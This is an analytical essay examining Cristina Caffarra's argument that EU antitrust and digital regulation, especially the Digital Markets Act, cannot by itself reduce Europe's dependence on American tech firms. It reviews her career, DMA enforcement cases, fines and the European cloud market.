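# Cristina Caffarra's argument that European regulation alone cannot counter Big Tech

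## Caffarra's career, the laws at issue and how the argument developed

Cristina Caffarra is an Italian competition economist who advised companies and public authorities in European competition cases for about 25 years. Many of these cases involved the largest American technology companies, or Big Tech. She now chairs the EuroStack Initiative Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for European-controlled digital infrastructure. She argues that the European Union (EU) misjudged its response to Big Tech by concentrating on writing and enforcing rules for American platforms. Meanwhile, European governments and companies came to rely on American suppliers at nearly every layer of the digital stack, meaning the chips, cables, data centres, cloud services and software on which apps run. In her view, rules alone will not reverse that dependence, and Europe needs an industrial policy, meaning deliberate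 government action to build up the sector through procurement, funding, standards or other means.

### The thesis

Caffarra's fullest statement of the argument is *For Digital Competition, Antitrust and Regulation are ‘Small Ball’* (2025), an essay on the site Tech Policy Press. "Small ball" is baseball slang for playing for small gains. She writes that Europe should not abandon antitrust enforcement or regulation, but that "relying only on them to the extent it did was a massive mistake". She argues that enforcement has been weak and slow, and that even where it does open a market, a European company still needs a business model, finance and customers before it can enter. She concludes that Europe has to build capacity directly.

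Caffarra puts more emphasis on regulation being insufficient than on it being necessary. She calls the enforcement of conduct rules a "no brainer", and in *Again: EuroStack is an Industrial Project*, a post on her Escape Forward newsletter from around the turn of 2026, she tells policymakers to carry on regulating as long as it does not absorb all their attention. Yet in the 2025 essay she also judges that antitrust could in principle keep markets open but that in practice "it can't and it didn't and it won't", which may seem to leave enforcement without a purpose. Her texts are easiest to reconcile as an argument about priorities, in which enforcement has some value but European policymakers greatly overrated it and should direct their next effort elsewhere.

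She blames Europe's lag on older structural weaknesses, such as fragmented national markets and a shortage of risk capital, and does not call for deregulation. In *Sabotaging Europe's Tech Efforts*, from early 2026, she attacks the "convenient narrative" that excess regulation explains Europe's problems. She cites the European Commission's own estimate that cutting red tape would yield €12 billion a year, or 0.07% of the EU's GDP. Press versions of her view are often blunter. EuroStack's *Press* page lists an article headlined "Stop regulation and start building now!" According to GRIP's *IAPP EU Data Protection Congress 2025*, she urged Europe to abandon its "obsession" with regulation in a keynote to privacy professionals. In her essay, she objects more narrowly to an obsession "at the expense of everything else".

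### Career and interests

From 2006 to 2022 Caffarra led the European competition practice of Charles River Associates (CRA), a consultancy that supplies economic evidence in merger reviews, investigations and court cases. The team had more than 100 economists, according to her biography on ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. In July 2022 she founded the European practice of another consultancy, Keystone, which she left in 2023. According to the disclosure under her autumn 2025 ProMarket column, *The New Geoeconomics of Hard Power Requires New Tools*, her clients at CRA included Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, News Corp and Uber, she advised public agencies on matters adverse to Google and Meta, and she has not actively consulted for clients or agencies since 2023.

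She is an honorary professor at University College London (UCL) and has a role at the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a network of economists, where she co-founded a group on competition policy. Global Data Innovation's biography also lists her as a 2026 fellow at DG GROW, the Commission department for the internal market and industry.

In the newsletter post, she writes that people who have never been through a case tend to imagine that enforcing "the law" automatically brings competition. Drawing on her casework, she describes vague drafting that the platforms' engineers and lawyers exploit, companies that stall while complaining that the regulator keeps changing its requirements, and challenges at every step. The cases she knew ended in fines, behavioural remedies or settlements, and in her judgment none of them materially changed the market.

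Caffarra has worked both for and against the platforms, which makes her testimony about procedure useful. Her testimony is weaker evidence of how well rules deter misconduct, since a consultant sees the disputes that reach a formal investigation but much less of the conduct that companies drop, or never try, because a rule exists. Her career in competition cases also gives no direct evidence on whether changing public procurement would produce a competitive European cloud provider.

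Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, three of the companies whose power in Europe Caffarra now wants to reduce, have paid her for advice. She disclosed all three as current or recent clients when she commented on the draft Digital Markets Act in 2021. It is hard to say how this work might bias her. She has no obvious motive for steering public contracts away from Amazon and Microsoft, though she might be more inclined than others to have a low opinion of the rules that bind them.

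Caffarra's more current interest, EuroStack, grew out of a conference at the European Parliament on 24 September 2024, which she organised with Francesca Bria, Meredith Whittaker, Alexandra Geese and Kai Zenner. The participants then took the idea in different directions, and the name now covers both a version built on public funding and Caffarra's industry-led version. EuroStack's *Who We Are* reports that nearly 300 technology businesses signed her group's letter to the Commission, and that the term appeared in the German governing coalition's programme in May 2025.

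EuroStack set up its foundation in October 2025. Its first board included executives of Proton, Nextcloud, Ecosia and other European technology firms, according to the group's *A foundation to BUILD*. Such companies stand to win customers from "Buy European" measures, which are rules or incentives that direct part of public or private spending to European suppliers. EuroStack says that it is not a lobby organisation and that nobody is paid to advocate on its behalf. Caffarra's ProMarket disclosure states that no party pays her for advice on the issues in the column, but it omits her role in EuroStack, to which the column refers readers. Even without such payments, the board members have a commercial stake. This matters most for her remedy, since her claim that enforcement has been slow can be checked against the public record.

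### What the laws do

Antitrust is the case-by-case enforcement of competition law against mergers, cartels and abuses of market power, usually after the harm has occurred. In an abuse case, the authority has to define a market and show that the company dominates it and that particular conduct damaged competition. The remedy tends to stay within that market. Caffarra's example is the Commission's case against Apple over "anti-steering" rules, which kept app developers from pointing users to offers outside Apple's store. Spotify brought the complaint, the Commission defined the market as music streaming, and the remedy did not cover other kinds of app.

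The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data and has applied since 2018. Fines can reach 4% of a company's global turnover. The law protects individuals and binds small firms as well as Google. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), a paper from the free-market think tank EPICENTER, argues that the cost of legal reviews, consent systems and data protection officers falls hardest on smaller firms and can entrench the dominant ones. Caffarra complains that the authorities never enforced the GDPR properly. She was an early supporter of joining data protection to antitrust and led an effort against Google's purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers. By her account, the Commission insisted on keeping the two fields apart.

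Legislators wrote the Digital Markets Act (DMA) specifically to restrain market power. Digital markets tend towards a single winner, and Bruegel (2021), a Brussels economic think tank, judged the existing competition tools too slow to deal with that. The DMA therefore sets conduct rules in advance. The Commission designates a company as a gatekeeper if businesses depend on its platform to reach customers, which it judges mainly by size. The thresholds include 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The gatekeeper must then follow a list of obligations, without the Commission having to prove harm in each market. For instance, it may not rank its own products more favourably than those of rivals, or use the non-public data of businesses on its platform to compete against them. These obligations have applied since March 2024, and by the start of 2026 they had led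 to two fines, both under appeal.

Caffarra and Scott Morton (2021) traced most of the obligations in the Commission's draft of the DMA to earlier antitrust cases, labelling individual rules "Apple", "Google" or "Amazon". They identified two goals in the draft, which were to remove obstacles to the entry of rivals and to secure fairness for businesses that depend on a platform. The draft kept break-ups as a last resort for repeat offenders. It relied on making room for new competitors but left open where they would come from.

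The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and places duties on providers of general-purpose models. It deals with the safety of AI systems and their effects on people's rights, and leaves market power to other laws. According to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), the EU has delayed enforcement of key provisions after industry complained that they could hinder innovation. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the Commission proposed alongside the DMA, covers illegal goods, services and content online, as well as the transparency of advertising and algorithms.

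So only antitrust and the DMA target market power. Caffarra does not always keep this distinction. In her 2025 essay, she writes that policymakers expected antitrust, the GDPR, the DMA and the DSA together to remove barriers to entry and so help European challengers emerge. That is a fair account of what people hoped the DMA would do, but it is a poor test of the GDPR, since a privacy law can succeed without producing a European cloud giant.

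### How her view of competition policy changed

In January 2021 Caffarra was asking for regulation with a wider reach. According to a summary of the DMA article on CRA's website, she and Scott Morton found that the proposal "makes good progress". They objected that its list of obligations focused on old cases and took too little account of how different platforms make their money, and that the proposal left merger control untouched. They considered the lack of merger reform serious because the large platforms had built their positions partly by buying potential rivals.

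By October 2023 Caffarra was asking what the DMA was meant to achieve. The summary of *Europe's Tech Regulation Is Not an Economic Policy*, a Project Syndicate commentary, calls the law "a positive step" but adds that applying outdated competition rules to the technology sector will not drive economic progress. Caffarra (2023) opens by complaining that nobody has said what success would look like, and quotes a senior competition official who would be happy "just to get the process right". She still saw a large role for antitrust, and the summary urges Europe to use it for broader social and economic goals.

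At an event in Brussels in early 2024, the Commission's top competition enforcer said that competition policy was neither the problem nor the solution on the big issues of the time, calling it "a side dish". Caffarra and Nathaniel Lane, an economist who studies industrial policy, replied that April in *Not a ‘side dish’*, published on VoxEU, CEPR's policy site. They argued that competition policy should help to design industrial policy. Governments were about to put large sums into strategic sectors, and competition experts could ensure that the money did not prop up national champions, the favoured domestic firms that earlier industrial policies had often protected at great expense. For this, Caffarra and Lane looked to the "antimonopoly" movement among President Biden's competition enforcers, who treated concentrated economic power as a harm to workers, small businesses and democracy as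 well as to consumers. Caffarra and Lane also rejected the Commission's habit of asking whether each intervention efficiently corrected a market failure, arguing that this test misses regional and social benefits and is hard to apply to policies that take many years to show results.

Much of the later thesis is already in that column. Caffarra and Lane wrote that antitrust enforcement in digital markets had failed, that "taming Big Tech" was getting too much attention relative to Europe's economic problems, and that Europe needed a digital industrial policy alongside its regulation. They also favoured EU-level public money for that policy, an idea Caffarra has since grown sceptical of. The date is relevant to the question of her interests because she was making the case for building five months before the conference that launched EuroStack, and before Donald Trump's return to office gave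 European politicians a new reason to worry about dependence on American technology.

*What Should Europe's "Do Something!" Moment Mean for Competition?* (February 2025) is more urgent in tone. The title refers to a plea to the European Parliament by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, whose September 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness had so far led to little action. Caffarra wanted Europe on a "quasi-war footing", and she called worry about future market power in strategic sectors "a rich-people's problem we can park for a while". She applied this view to the British authority's decision to let the mobile operators Vodafone and Three merge in return for promises of investment. Many academics objected that fewer operators would mean higher prices, but she did not find the decision particularly disturbing, provided that someone monitored the promises. She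 still saw a place for the competition agencies, and was somewhat encouraged by five national agency heads who had spoken at her conference about bringing competition into the design of industrial policy.

That encouragement had mostly gone by autumn 2025. In the ProMarket column, Caffarra returned to the official's phrase "side dish", which she had objected to in 2024 for underselling what competition policy could do. She now half accepted it, writing that European antitrust may indeed be just a side dish, one "of its own making". She criticised the agencies for keeping their work narrow. They had spent months reviewing a merger of two snack and confectionery companies, Mars and Kellanova, before clearing it without conditions, and they had little to contribute on industrial policy, trade or labour. She still thought competition thinking should lead the design of industrial policy, but she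 advised other policymakers not to expect it soon.

Her position on antimonopoly changed in substance. In 2024 she wanted it to be a foundation of industrial policy, so that public investment would not create new monopolies. In the newsletter post written around the turn of 2026, she tells critics to drop antimonopoly language altogether when they discuss European technology firms, arguing that these firms are too small to have market power and will stay so for years. That is plausible as a description of the present, but the 2024 column was concerned with a later stage. It quoted Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, asking what conditions governments attach to subsidies, and a government has to settle those conditions before the recipients grow large.

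## Why DMA enforcement has been slow, and how weak it has been

Caffarra's case for building starts from the claim that Europe has failed to enforce its rules. "Nothing has been effective," she told a conference in May 2025, according to Brussels Signal's *EU tech law struggles to cope with Big Tech behemoths*. She added that by the time the DMA's intended changes arrive, "it is far too late". A Commission spokesperson replied that officials were in regular contact with the gatekeepers and pointed to the fines on Apple and Meta three weeks earlier. Caffarra attributes the failure to the companies' incentives, the limits of the remedies and pressure from Washington. The evidence for these explanations is uneven.

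### The incentive to delay

Caffarra (2024), in *Europe Needs to Do More than Scratch at the Ramparts*, treats resistance to the DMA as a rational business decision. A gatekeeper earns money from the practices the law prohibits, so it gains from every month it can continue them. She writes that even a six-month delay is a victory.

A gatekeeper's gain from delay can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose a prohibited practice brings the company €100 million a month in extra profit, and it stops only when the Commission rules against it. If the investigation takes 12 months, the company gains €1.2 billion, pays a fine of €500 million, equal to five months of the extra profit, and keeps €700 million. If the investigation takes 24 months and the fine stays the same, it keeps €1.9 billion. To remove the gain from delay, the fine would have to rise by €100 million for each extra month.

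The real calculation is less favourable to the company. The Commission considers how long a breach lasted when it sets a fine, so a longer case should lead to a larger fine. Businesses can also sue for damages in national courts, although the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which sets out the evidence for its first review of the DMA, reports only about ten national proceedings that relied on the law. The whole example depends on the monthly gain, which outsiders can rarely estimate well.

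Caffarra also complains that companies appealing their fines mostly provide bank guarantees instead of paying. This probably matters less than it seems. At 5% interest, delaying a €500 million payment for four years is worth about €90 million, which is less than the practice in the example earns in a month. A company that loses its appeal also owes interest on the fine. An appeal does not normally suspend the order to change the conduct either. Meta appealed against its fine but still gave users a new option with less personalised advertising in January 2026.

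Under the DMA, the Commission should try to reach a decision within 12 months of opening a case. By the April 2026 review, it had opened six non-compliance proceedings. The table includes the two Google decisions that followed in July.

| Company and conduct | Opened | Outcome | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple: limits on steering users to offers outside the App Store | 25 March 2024 | €500 million fine, 23 April 2025 | 13 months |
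| Meta: making users consent to data combination or pay | 25 March 2024 | €200 million fine, 23 April 2025 | 13 months |
| Apple: browser choice screen and default settings | 25 March 2024 | Closed in April 2025 after Apple made changes | 13 months |
| Google: favouring its own services in Search | 25 March 2024 | €460 million fine, 23 July 2026 | 28 months |
| Google: limits on steering users to offers outside Google Play | 25 March 2024 | €430 million fine, 23 July 2026 | 28 months |
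| Apple: conditions for rival app stores | 24 June 2024 | Preliminary finding of a breach in April 2025, still open in April 2026 | 22 months by then |

Three of the cases ended about a month after the target date, so Caffarra's complaint about speed fits the Google cases much better than the others. *Case DMA.100193* (2026), the European Commission's decision on Google Search, gives the timeline of that investigation. The Commission sent Google four requests for information between May and August 2024 and had the last answer by 9 September. It issued its preliminary findings on 19 March 2025 and fined Google 16 months later.

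Google confirmed in its March 2025 compliance report that it had made no further changes to its search measures since the obligations began to apply a year earlier. By July 2026 it was testing new ways of displaying shopping, hotel and flight results, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). This is roughly how a company that profits from waiting would behave. But the Commission decides when to close a case, so Google's incentives do not explain why officials let the final stage run for 16 months.

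Caffarra wrote in 2024 that the DMA had turned out to be "every bit as hard to enforce as antitrust". This looks wrong on speed. The Commission took about six and a half years to reach its June 2017 decision in the antitrust case over Google's comparison-shopping service. The DMA case took less than half as long and covered many more services.

### Complainants and the reach of remedies

Caffarra argues that the complainants with the most money and patience set the regulators' priorities. In 2024 she named Epic, Spotify, Match, Slack and DuckDuckGo as the most vocal corporate supporters of regulation, and noted that smaller European firms were not eager to call it transformational. Three of the six proceedings concern app stores, over which Epic and Spotify have campaigned for years. But many small developers sell through the same stores, so the choice of cases does not prove that the large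 complainants set the priorities.

The DMA's procedure better supports her claim. In *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, a 2026 paper for the Italian institute IAI, Küsters points out that outsiders have no formal right under the DMA to complain, see the case documents or receive a reasoned decision. They can only supply information and hope that officials act on it, which favours companies that can afford to keep doing so. Respondents to the Commission's consultation said that small firms have to spend heavily to invoke their interoperability rights, which let them connect products to a gatekeeper's system. The Commission does run an anonymous whistleblower tool, which had received 152 submissions by the time of the review. In several instances, these triggered or supported an investigation.

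DMA remedies are less narrow than antitrust remedies. Each DMA decision still covers a particular obligation on a particular service, but the Search decision identifies nine Google services that the company ranked too favourably, from shopping units to a solitaire game, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*. The 2017 antitrust decision covered only comparison shopping.

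Caffarra's deeper objection is that conduct rules leave the companies' assets and business models intact. She reports that gatekeepers privately admit the rules are annoying and costly but do not threaten their core business. Readers cannot check these conversations, and Apple, for one, has litigated as if much were at stake, challenging its designation as a gatekeeper, its fine and two decisions on how it must open its devices to rival products. These lawsuits could also fit her argument, since a lawsuit is cheap if it helps to preserve a profitable practice for a few more months.

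She also writes that breakups are "out of scope" in European regulation, but the DMA does allow them. If a gatekeeper receives three non-compliance decisions within eight years, the Commission can investigate it for systematic non-compliance and may eventually order structural remedies, such as the sale of part of the business. Google has received two such decisions since July 2026. Caffarra may still be right in practice, because the Commission has set fines so far below its limits that it seems unlikely to order a breakup soon.

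### Small fines under a strong law

Caffarra has remarked that fines are often no more than a day's revenue. The April 2025 fines were each about half a day's revenue. Apple reported sales of $391 billion for its 2024 financial year, or about $1.07 billion a day. Its €500 million fine, roughly $570 million at the exchange rate of the time, equalled about 13 hours of revenue. Meta's revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion, or about $450 million a day, and its €200 million fine, some $230 million, equalled about 12 hours. Measured against net profit, the fines equalled a little over two days for Apple and about a day and a third for Meta. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown* that the two Google fines totalled $1 billion. That is slightly less than a day's revenue for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had revenue of more than $400 billion in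 2025.

A fine's share of worldwide revenue is a poor guide to deterrence, which depends on how the fine compares with the company's profit from the prohibited practice in Europe. A fine worth half a day of global sales could in principle exceed that profit, though this seems unlikely for app store commissions and personalised advertising.

The DMA allows much larger fines. Heinz and Batista Cabanas, in *Two years of DMA*, give the maximum as 10% of a company's annual revenue, or 20% for repeated violations, with periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue. For Apple, 10% would have been about $39 billion. Its actual fine was around 1.5% of that, and Meta's was about 1.4% of its own maximum. A periodic penalty at the full rate would cost Apple about $53 million a day, or $1.6 billion a month, many times the gain in the invented example.

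In cases like these, however, periodic penalties can start only after the company has failed to obey a decision, so they do nothing to prevent delay during the investigation. The Commission has been patient even after a decision. Its April 2025 decision gave Apple 60 days to comply, and a year later officials were still assessing Apple's revised terms.

Some of the weakness does lie in the law. The 12-month target for non-compliance cases is only indicative, whereas the DMA sets a six-month deadline for "specification" proceedings, in which the Commission spells out what a gatekeeper must do without finding a breach or imposing a fine. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) records that the Commission opened two of these proceedings against Google on 27 January 2026 and issued binding measures on 16 July. It therefore met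 the firm deadline against the same company whose fines came 16 months after the target. Specification is easier, since a company facing a large fine needs more time to defend itself, but the contrast still supports the respondents who asked for binding deadlines in non-compliance cases. The Commission rejected their request in the review and judged its existing sanctions sufficient to deter.

### Pressure from Washington

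Caffarra also blames American pressure for discouraging action. Küsters writes that President Trump, on his first day back in office in January 2025, told his trade officials to treat foreign rules aimed at American technology companies as a trade irritant. A memorandum the next month named EU digital regulation as a threat to American commercial interests.

Its effect on the Commission is much harder to establish. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reportedly delayed a finished billion-euro fine against Google, according to *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi wrote that this would be a serious breach of independent enforcement if confirmed. Küsters cites similar reports that commissioners intervened after American diplomatic pressure. Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president responsible for the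 DMA, categorically denied giving in. She told the European Parliament in April 2026, "Don't believe the rumours", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs implore European Commission to toughen up implementation of Digital Markets Act*.

The Commission then fined Google in July while Washington was preparing new tariffs, as Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reported. The pressure therefore did not prevent the fine, but it may have delayed it. A delay of this kind would help explain the 16-month final stage, though the talks with Google over its changes to search results would too. The total of €890 million is close to the billion that EDRi mentioned, so there is little reason to suspect a large reduction.

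Küsters tried to measure the effect by counting official DMA documents in an academic database. He compared the period from March 2024 to Trump's inauguration with the months from then to May 2026. The total number of documents rose by 18%, from 3.44 to 4.05 a month, while formal enforcement decisions fell by 37%, from 1.34 to 0.85 a month. Press releases became more frequent, and records of workshops with outside parties dropped from 12 to four. He concludes that enforcement became "more communicative and less binding". He accepts that the figures do not prove political interference, and that a maturing law or a shortage of staff could produce the same pattern.

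The monthly rates work out at about 14 formal decisions in each period, so the rate fell because the later period was longer. The count gives every decision the same weight, whether it designates a gatekeeper or fines one. The earlier period included the designations of Booking.com and of Apple's iPad operating system, and such work naturally declines once a law is in operation. The fines on Apple and Meta came in the later period, and those on Google came after the count ended. The workshop figure is also doubtful, because the Commission held six sessions with gatekeepers in June and July 2025 alone, with 1,800 registered participants. Above all, the number of documents does not show whether any company changed its behaviour or any user switched to a rival.

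### What the 2026 review found

The Commission's review found that the DMA had a "tangible positive impact" across all the obligations but had not yet fully achieved its objectives. Officials had little time to observe the effects. According to an article from the European University Institute (EUI), the law entered into force in November 2022, but real enforcement started only in March 2024 because the Commission first had to designate the companies and give them six months to adapt.

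The figures on browsers are the most encouraging. Apple and Google now show users a choice screen with rival browsers in random order. Aloha, a small browser company, reported a 250% increase in new users, and Opera reported 164% growth in new EU users on iPhones. Firefox's daily users on iOS doubled in Germany and France. However, these figures come from the browser makers, and growth rates can be high when a company starts with very few users. They also do not show how many people left Safari. In November 2026 the Commission was still in talks to ensure that rival browsers "can effectively compete" with Safari on iPhones and iPads, according to Open Web Advocacy's *Commission Responds, Declares Browser Competition a Digital Markets Act Priority*.

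Before the DMA, iPhone users could download native apps only from Apple's App Store. Several other stores now operate, including the Epic Games Store, Aptoide and AltStore PAL, but it is unclear how much people use them. According to the review, public data on user numbers are hard to obtain. Epic added apps every month in 2025, though fewer on Apple's system than on Android.

Results on interoperability vary by company. Apple received 102 requests from developers between May and December 2025, and by its 2026 compliance report it had released solutions in response to 22 requests. Google had received 57 public requests by March 2026 and had released no solutions in response. In messaging, two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, launched services in November 2025 that can exchange messages with WhatsApp.

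The DMA's most immediate effect may be on privacy. Gatekeepers must now ask users before combining their data across services, and at some gatekeepers more than 45% of users refuse. The review also mentions evidence that the Commission's scrutiny has deterred gatekeepers from problematic conduct, though it gives no examples. Caffarra would rarely have seen this kind of deterrence in her casework.

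These results contradict the claim that nothing has been effective, at least for the DMA by 2026. They do not show that any gatekeeper has lost much market power, let alone that European companies have grown as a result. The Commission was also assessing its own work, partly with figures from companies that benefit from the rules or have to follow them.

Many supporters of the DMA agree with Caffarra about its enforcement but reject her low opinion of the law itself. EDRi welcomes the choice screens and consent requests but sees "massive cases of non-compliance", and wants the Commission to require compliance rather than negotiate it. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Heinz and Batista Cabanas that dialogue has its limits and that the Commission needs to become tougher. In the Parliament, a draft resolution of April 2026 called the first fines "relatively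 modest", warned that they might not deter, and asked for significantly more enforcement staff. These critics see weak enforcement as a reason to enforce the law harder, not as a reason for Europe to put its next effort elsewhere.

The technology industry objects to the law itself. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Apple, Amazon, Google and Meta, says the DMA costs smaller firms that depend on gatekeepers between €8 billion and €114 billion a year. The top of that range is 14 times the bottom, which suggests that the estimate is very uncertain. Andreas Schwab, who steered the law through the Parliament, sees little evidence so far of systemic harm.

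Ribera accepts that some people find the pace too slow, and agrees that the Commission needs significant resources. She argues that decisions have to be legally sound because the companies will challenge them in court. The courts have so far given her some support. In July 2026 the EU's General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper for the App Store and iOS, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). A month earlier an EU court had partly sided with Meta, which Euronews described as a setback for the Commission in *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026). The appeals against the 2025 fines will be a better test of her argument, but the courts do not appear to have ruled on them by early December 2026. The Commission took 13 months to prepare the decisions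 imposing those fines. If they survive appeal, it will be harder to argue that the Commission needed 28 months to reach sound decisions against Google.

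## Why restraining the large platforms would not by itself create a European industry

The second step of Caffarra's argument would hold even if the Commission enforced every rule on time. A regulator can force a dominant company to open its market, but people still have to found European rivals, finance them and buy from them. Europe also depends on American suppliers for much more than the apps and platforms that the DMA has mainly covered.

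### Access and ownership

Caffarra made the point in August 2024 with a comparison to Gormenghast, the castle in Mervyn Peake's novels. Its rulers live in isolation while villagers called the Bright Carvers scrape a living beneath the walls. Once a year the Carvers may enter to present their work, which is burned before they have to leave. In her version, the castle is everything the American companies own, including closed source code, stores of data, cloud computing and cables, and the Carvers are the Europeans who stand at the gate announcing new rules.

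Under the DMA, Apple must allow other app stores on the iPhone, but it still owns the operating system and designs the interfaces those stores use. Caffarra welcomes choice screens, extra app stores and interoperability, and thinks regulation "might get us some of the way along". But she objects that a European business relying on such access still depends on what the platform's owner decides next.

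This is less convincing as a general account of how companies grow. Unlike the Carvers, who gain nothing from their visit, Spotify became a large European company while selling through app stores it does not own. Ownership matters most where the owner can withdraw something that customers cannot quickly replace. Caffarra mentions that Meta and Apple had held back some AI services from Europe, citing regulatory uncertainty. She treats this as a sign of dependence, but an opponent of regulation could use the same example to argue that the rules keep services out of Europe.

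In her October 2025 "small ball" essay, Caffarra dismisses as "magical thinking" the belief that a European industry would appear by itself once Europe had restrained the incumbents. For example, the messaging start-ups BirdyChat and Haiket can now exchange messages with WhatsApp, so their users no longer have to persuade all their friends to switch. But the start-ups still have to give people a reason to install another messenger and find a way to earn money while competing with a free one.

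### The European cloud market

Cloud providers rent out computing power, storage and software from their own data centres. European providers more than tripled their revenue in Europe between 2017 and 2024, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). But the European market grew sixfold over the same period, to €61 billion, so their share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed at about that level since. That share is worth about €9 billion a year, and at 29% it would be nearly €18 billion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70% of the market, while SAP and Deutsche Telekom, the largest European providers, have 2% each.

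Berjon, Caffarra and colleagues (2025) were gloomier in EuroStack's pitch paper, *#EUROSTACK*. They wrote that the European share had shrunk "close to single digits" and that the industry could be extinct in three to five years if the decline since 2017 continued. By Synergy's figures, the decline had already stopped by 2022, but its analysts still do not expect European providers to gain much ground. They think these companies will have to settle for a niche in "sovereign" services, according to TelecomTV's *Europe’s cloud players are minnows on their home turf*.

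Customers find it hard to leave a cloud provider. A company that has built its applications with Amazon's own tools may have to adapt them and reorganise its data before moving elsewhere. Rising prices suggest that suppliers benefit from this. According to CIO Platform's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026), a survey of 54 chief information officers found that cloud and software costs had risen by an average of 8.7% a year over three years, or about 28% in total. Increases at contract renewal reached 51%. The sample is small, and the study was commissioned by Cigref, a club of large French companies that buy these services. Some of the increase may come from heavier use.

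A law can reduce some of these costs, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company pays an American provider €1 million a year, and a European rival offers an equivalent service for €900,000. To switch, the company would have to spend €400,000 rewriting its applications and pay the old provider €50,000 to transfer its data out. At a saving of €100,000 a year, it would take four and a half years to recover that money. Banning the transfer fee would cut this to four years. If common technical standards also halved the cost of rewriting, it would fall to two. But if the European rival lacks a service the company needs, the company will probably stay with the American provider.

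The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, deals with the first two costs. It requires cloud providers to remove contractual and technical obstacles to switching, and from 12 January 2027 it bans charges for switching, including data-transfer fees. Until then, providers may charge no more than their own costs. After that date, they may still charge customers who run services on two clouds at once for data transfer, but only at cost. For basic computing and storage, the old provider must also help the customer reach comparable functionality on the new service. For more specialised services, providers mainly have to offer open interfaces and exportable data, so customers still have to do much of the rewriting.

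Fees alone probably do not explain the low European share. In early 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft each announced that customers leaving their clouds altogether could move their data out for free. The European share for that year was still around 15%. Companies had only a few months to move their systems, but the result fits the example, in which the fee is a small part of the cost.

The European Commission has only recently applied the DMA to cloud services. The law has covered cloud computing from the start, but its size thresholds count users in a way that suits consumer platforms. At the end of 2025 the Commission was supervising seven gatekeepers and 23 of their services, none of them a cloud service. It had just opened investigations into Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, according to its *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025).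 On 8 December 2026 it designated both, according to El Folio's *La UE pone bajo vigilancia la nube de Amazon y Microsoft* (2026) and Novinky.cz's *Brusel označil nové gatekeepery. Amazon a Microsoft čekají přísnější pravidla* (2026). The companies have until June 2027 to comply, more than three years after the first gatekeepers had to. Amazon has said it will appeal.

The designations weaken Caffarra's complaint that European rules deal only with the surface of the digital economy, and they may help customers bargain with AWS and Azure. However, the DMA's existing obligations may not address the problems of the cloud market. A ban on ranking one's own products first, for instance, does little for a company that cannot afford to rewrite its software for another cloud provider. The Commission opened a third investigation in November 2025 into whether the obligations fit the cloud market, and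 it was still under way when the Commission set out its preliminary view of AWS and Azure in June.

The legal basis could also fail in court. ICLE's *Clouded Judgment*, a brief from an American law-and-economics centre, argues that the Commission has confused being large with being a gatekeeper. A shop that rents its servers from AWS reaches its customers through the web, and they seldom know which cloud it uses. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) answers that businesses rely on these services to reach their customers, and that lock-in and high switching costs entrench Amazon and Microsoft.

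Microsoft complains that the Commission left out Google Cloud. The omission also matters to Caffarra's argument, because customers who find it easier to leave AWS may well move to Google, which would increase competition but not European providers' share of the market.

So far, the DMA has applied to AI mostly through services it already covers. The Commission found in June that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud, and in July it told Google how to open Android to rival AI services. In its April 2026 review, the Commission promised to monitor AI services but announced no designation of any, according to Pinsent Masons' *DMA focus switches to AI and cloud computing*. The DMA does not cover chips or cables, which are not on its list of services.

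Even an ideal set of cloud rules would not pay for European data centres. Berjon and colleagues report that European telecom operators, facing poor returns on capital, largely shelved their plans to offer their own clouds and became partners of the hyperscalers instead. Easier switching would strengthen the case for investing, but the operators would still need to find the money and the customers. Their retreat supports Caffarra's second step better than the fall in market share does, since that fall happened before the DMA applied to anyone.

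### What the dependence figures measure

In the 2025 essay, Caffarra writes that European companies and governments pay American suppliers "at least a quarter of a trillion" each year for cloud and software services. This matches the €264 billion estimate in *La dépendance technologique au cloud-logiciel américain* (Bersinger, 2025), a study by the French consultancy Asterès of the economic effects of these purchases. Cigref commissioned that study as well, and Sylvain Bersinger states that Asterès worked with complete independence.

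The study found that 83% of European companies' spending on cloud and software goes to American suppliers, according to the chair of a French parliamentary committee in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026). Together the two numbers imply total spending of about €318 billion. The chair was describing purchases by companies, so the figure may not support Caffarra's remark that taxpayers fund much of the spending.

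Most of the money also seems to go on software. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 70% of the cloud market as Synergy measures it, which is about €43 billion, or roughly a sixth of the €264 billion. The sources define their markets differently, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. A European company that built excellent data centres would therefore compete for a fairly small part of the total. It would not compete for what companies spend on office software or business databases.

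The €264 billion is also gross spending, which is different from a loss to Europe, because customers receive something in return and some of the value arises outside the United States. A witness before the Assemblée nationale put the American share of the value added at 80%, but thought that almost all of the value ended up in the United States in practice. Estimating what Europe would gain by buying at home would require knowing which services have European equivalents, what these cost and how well they work.

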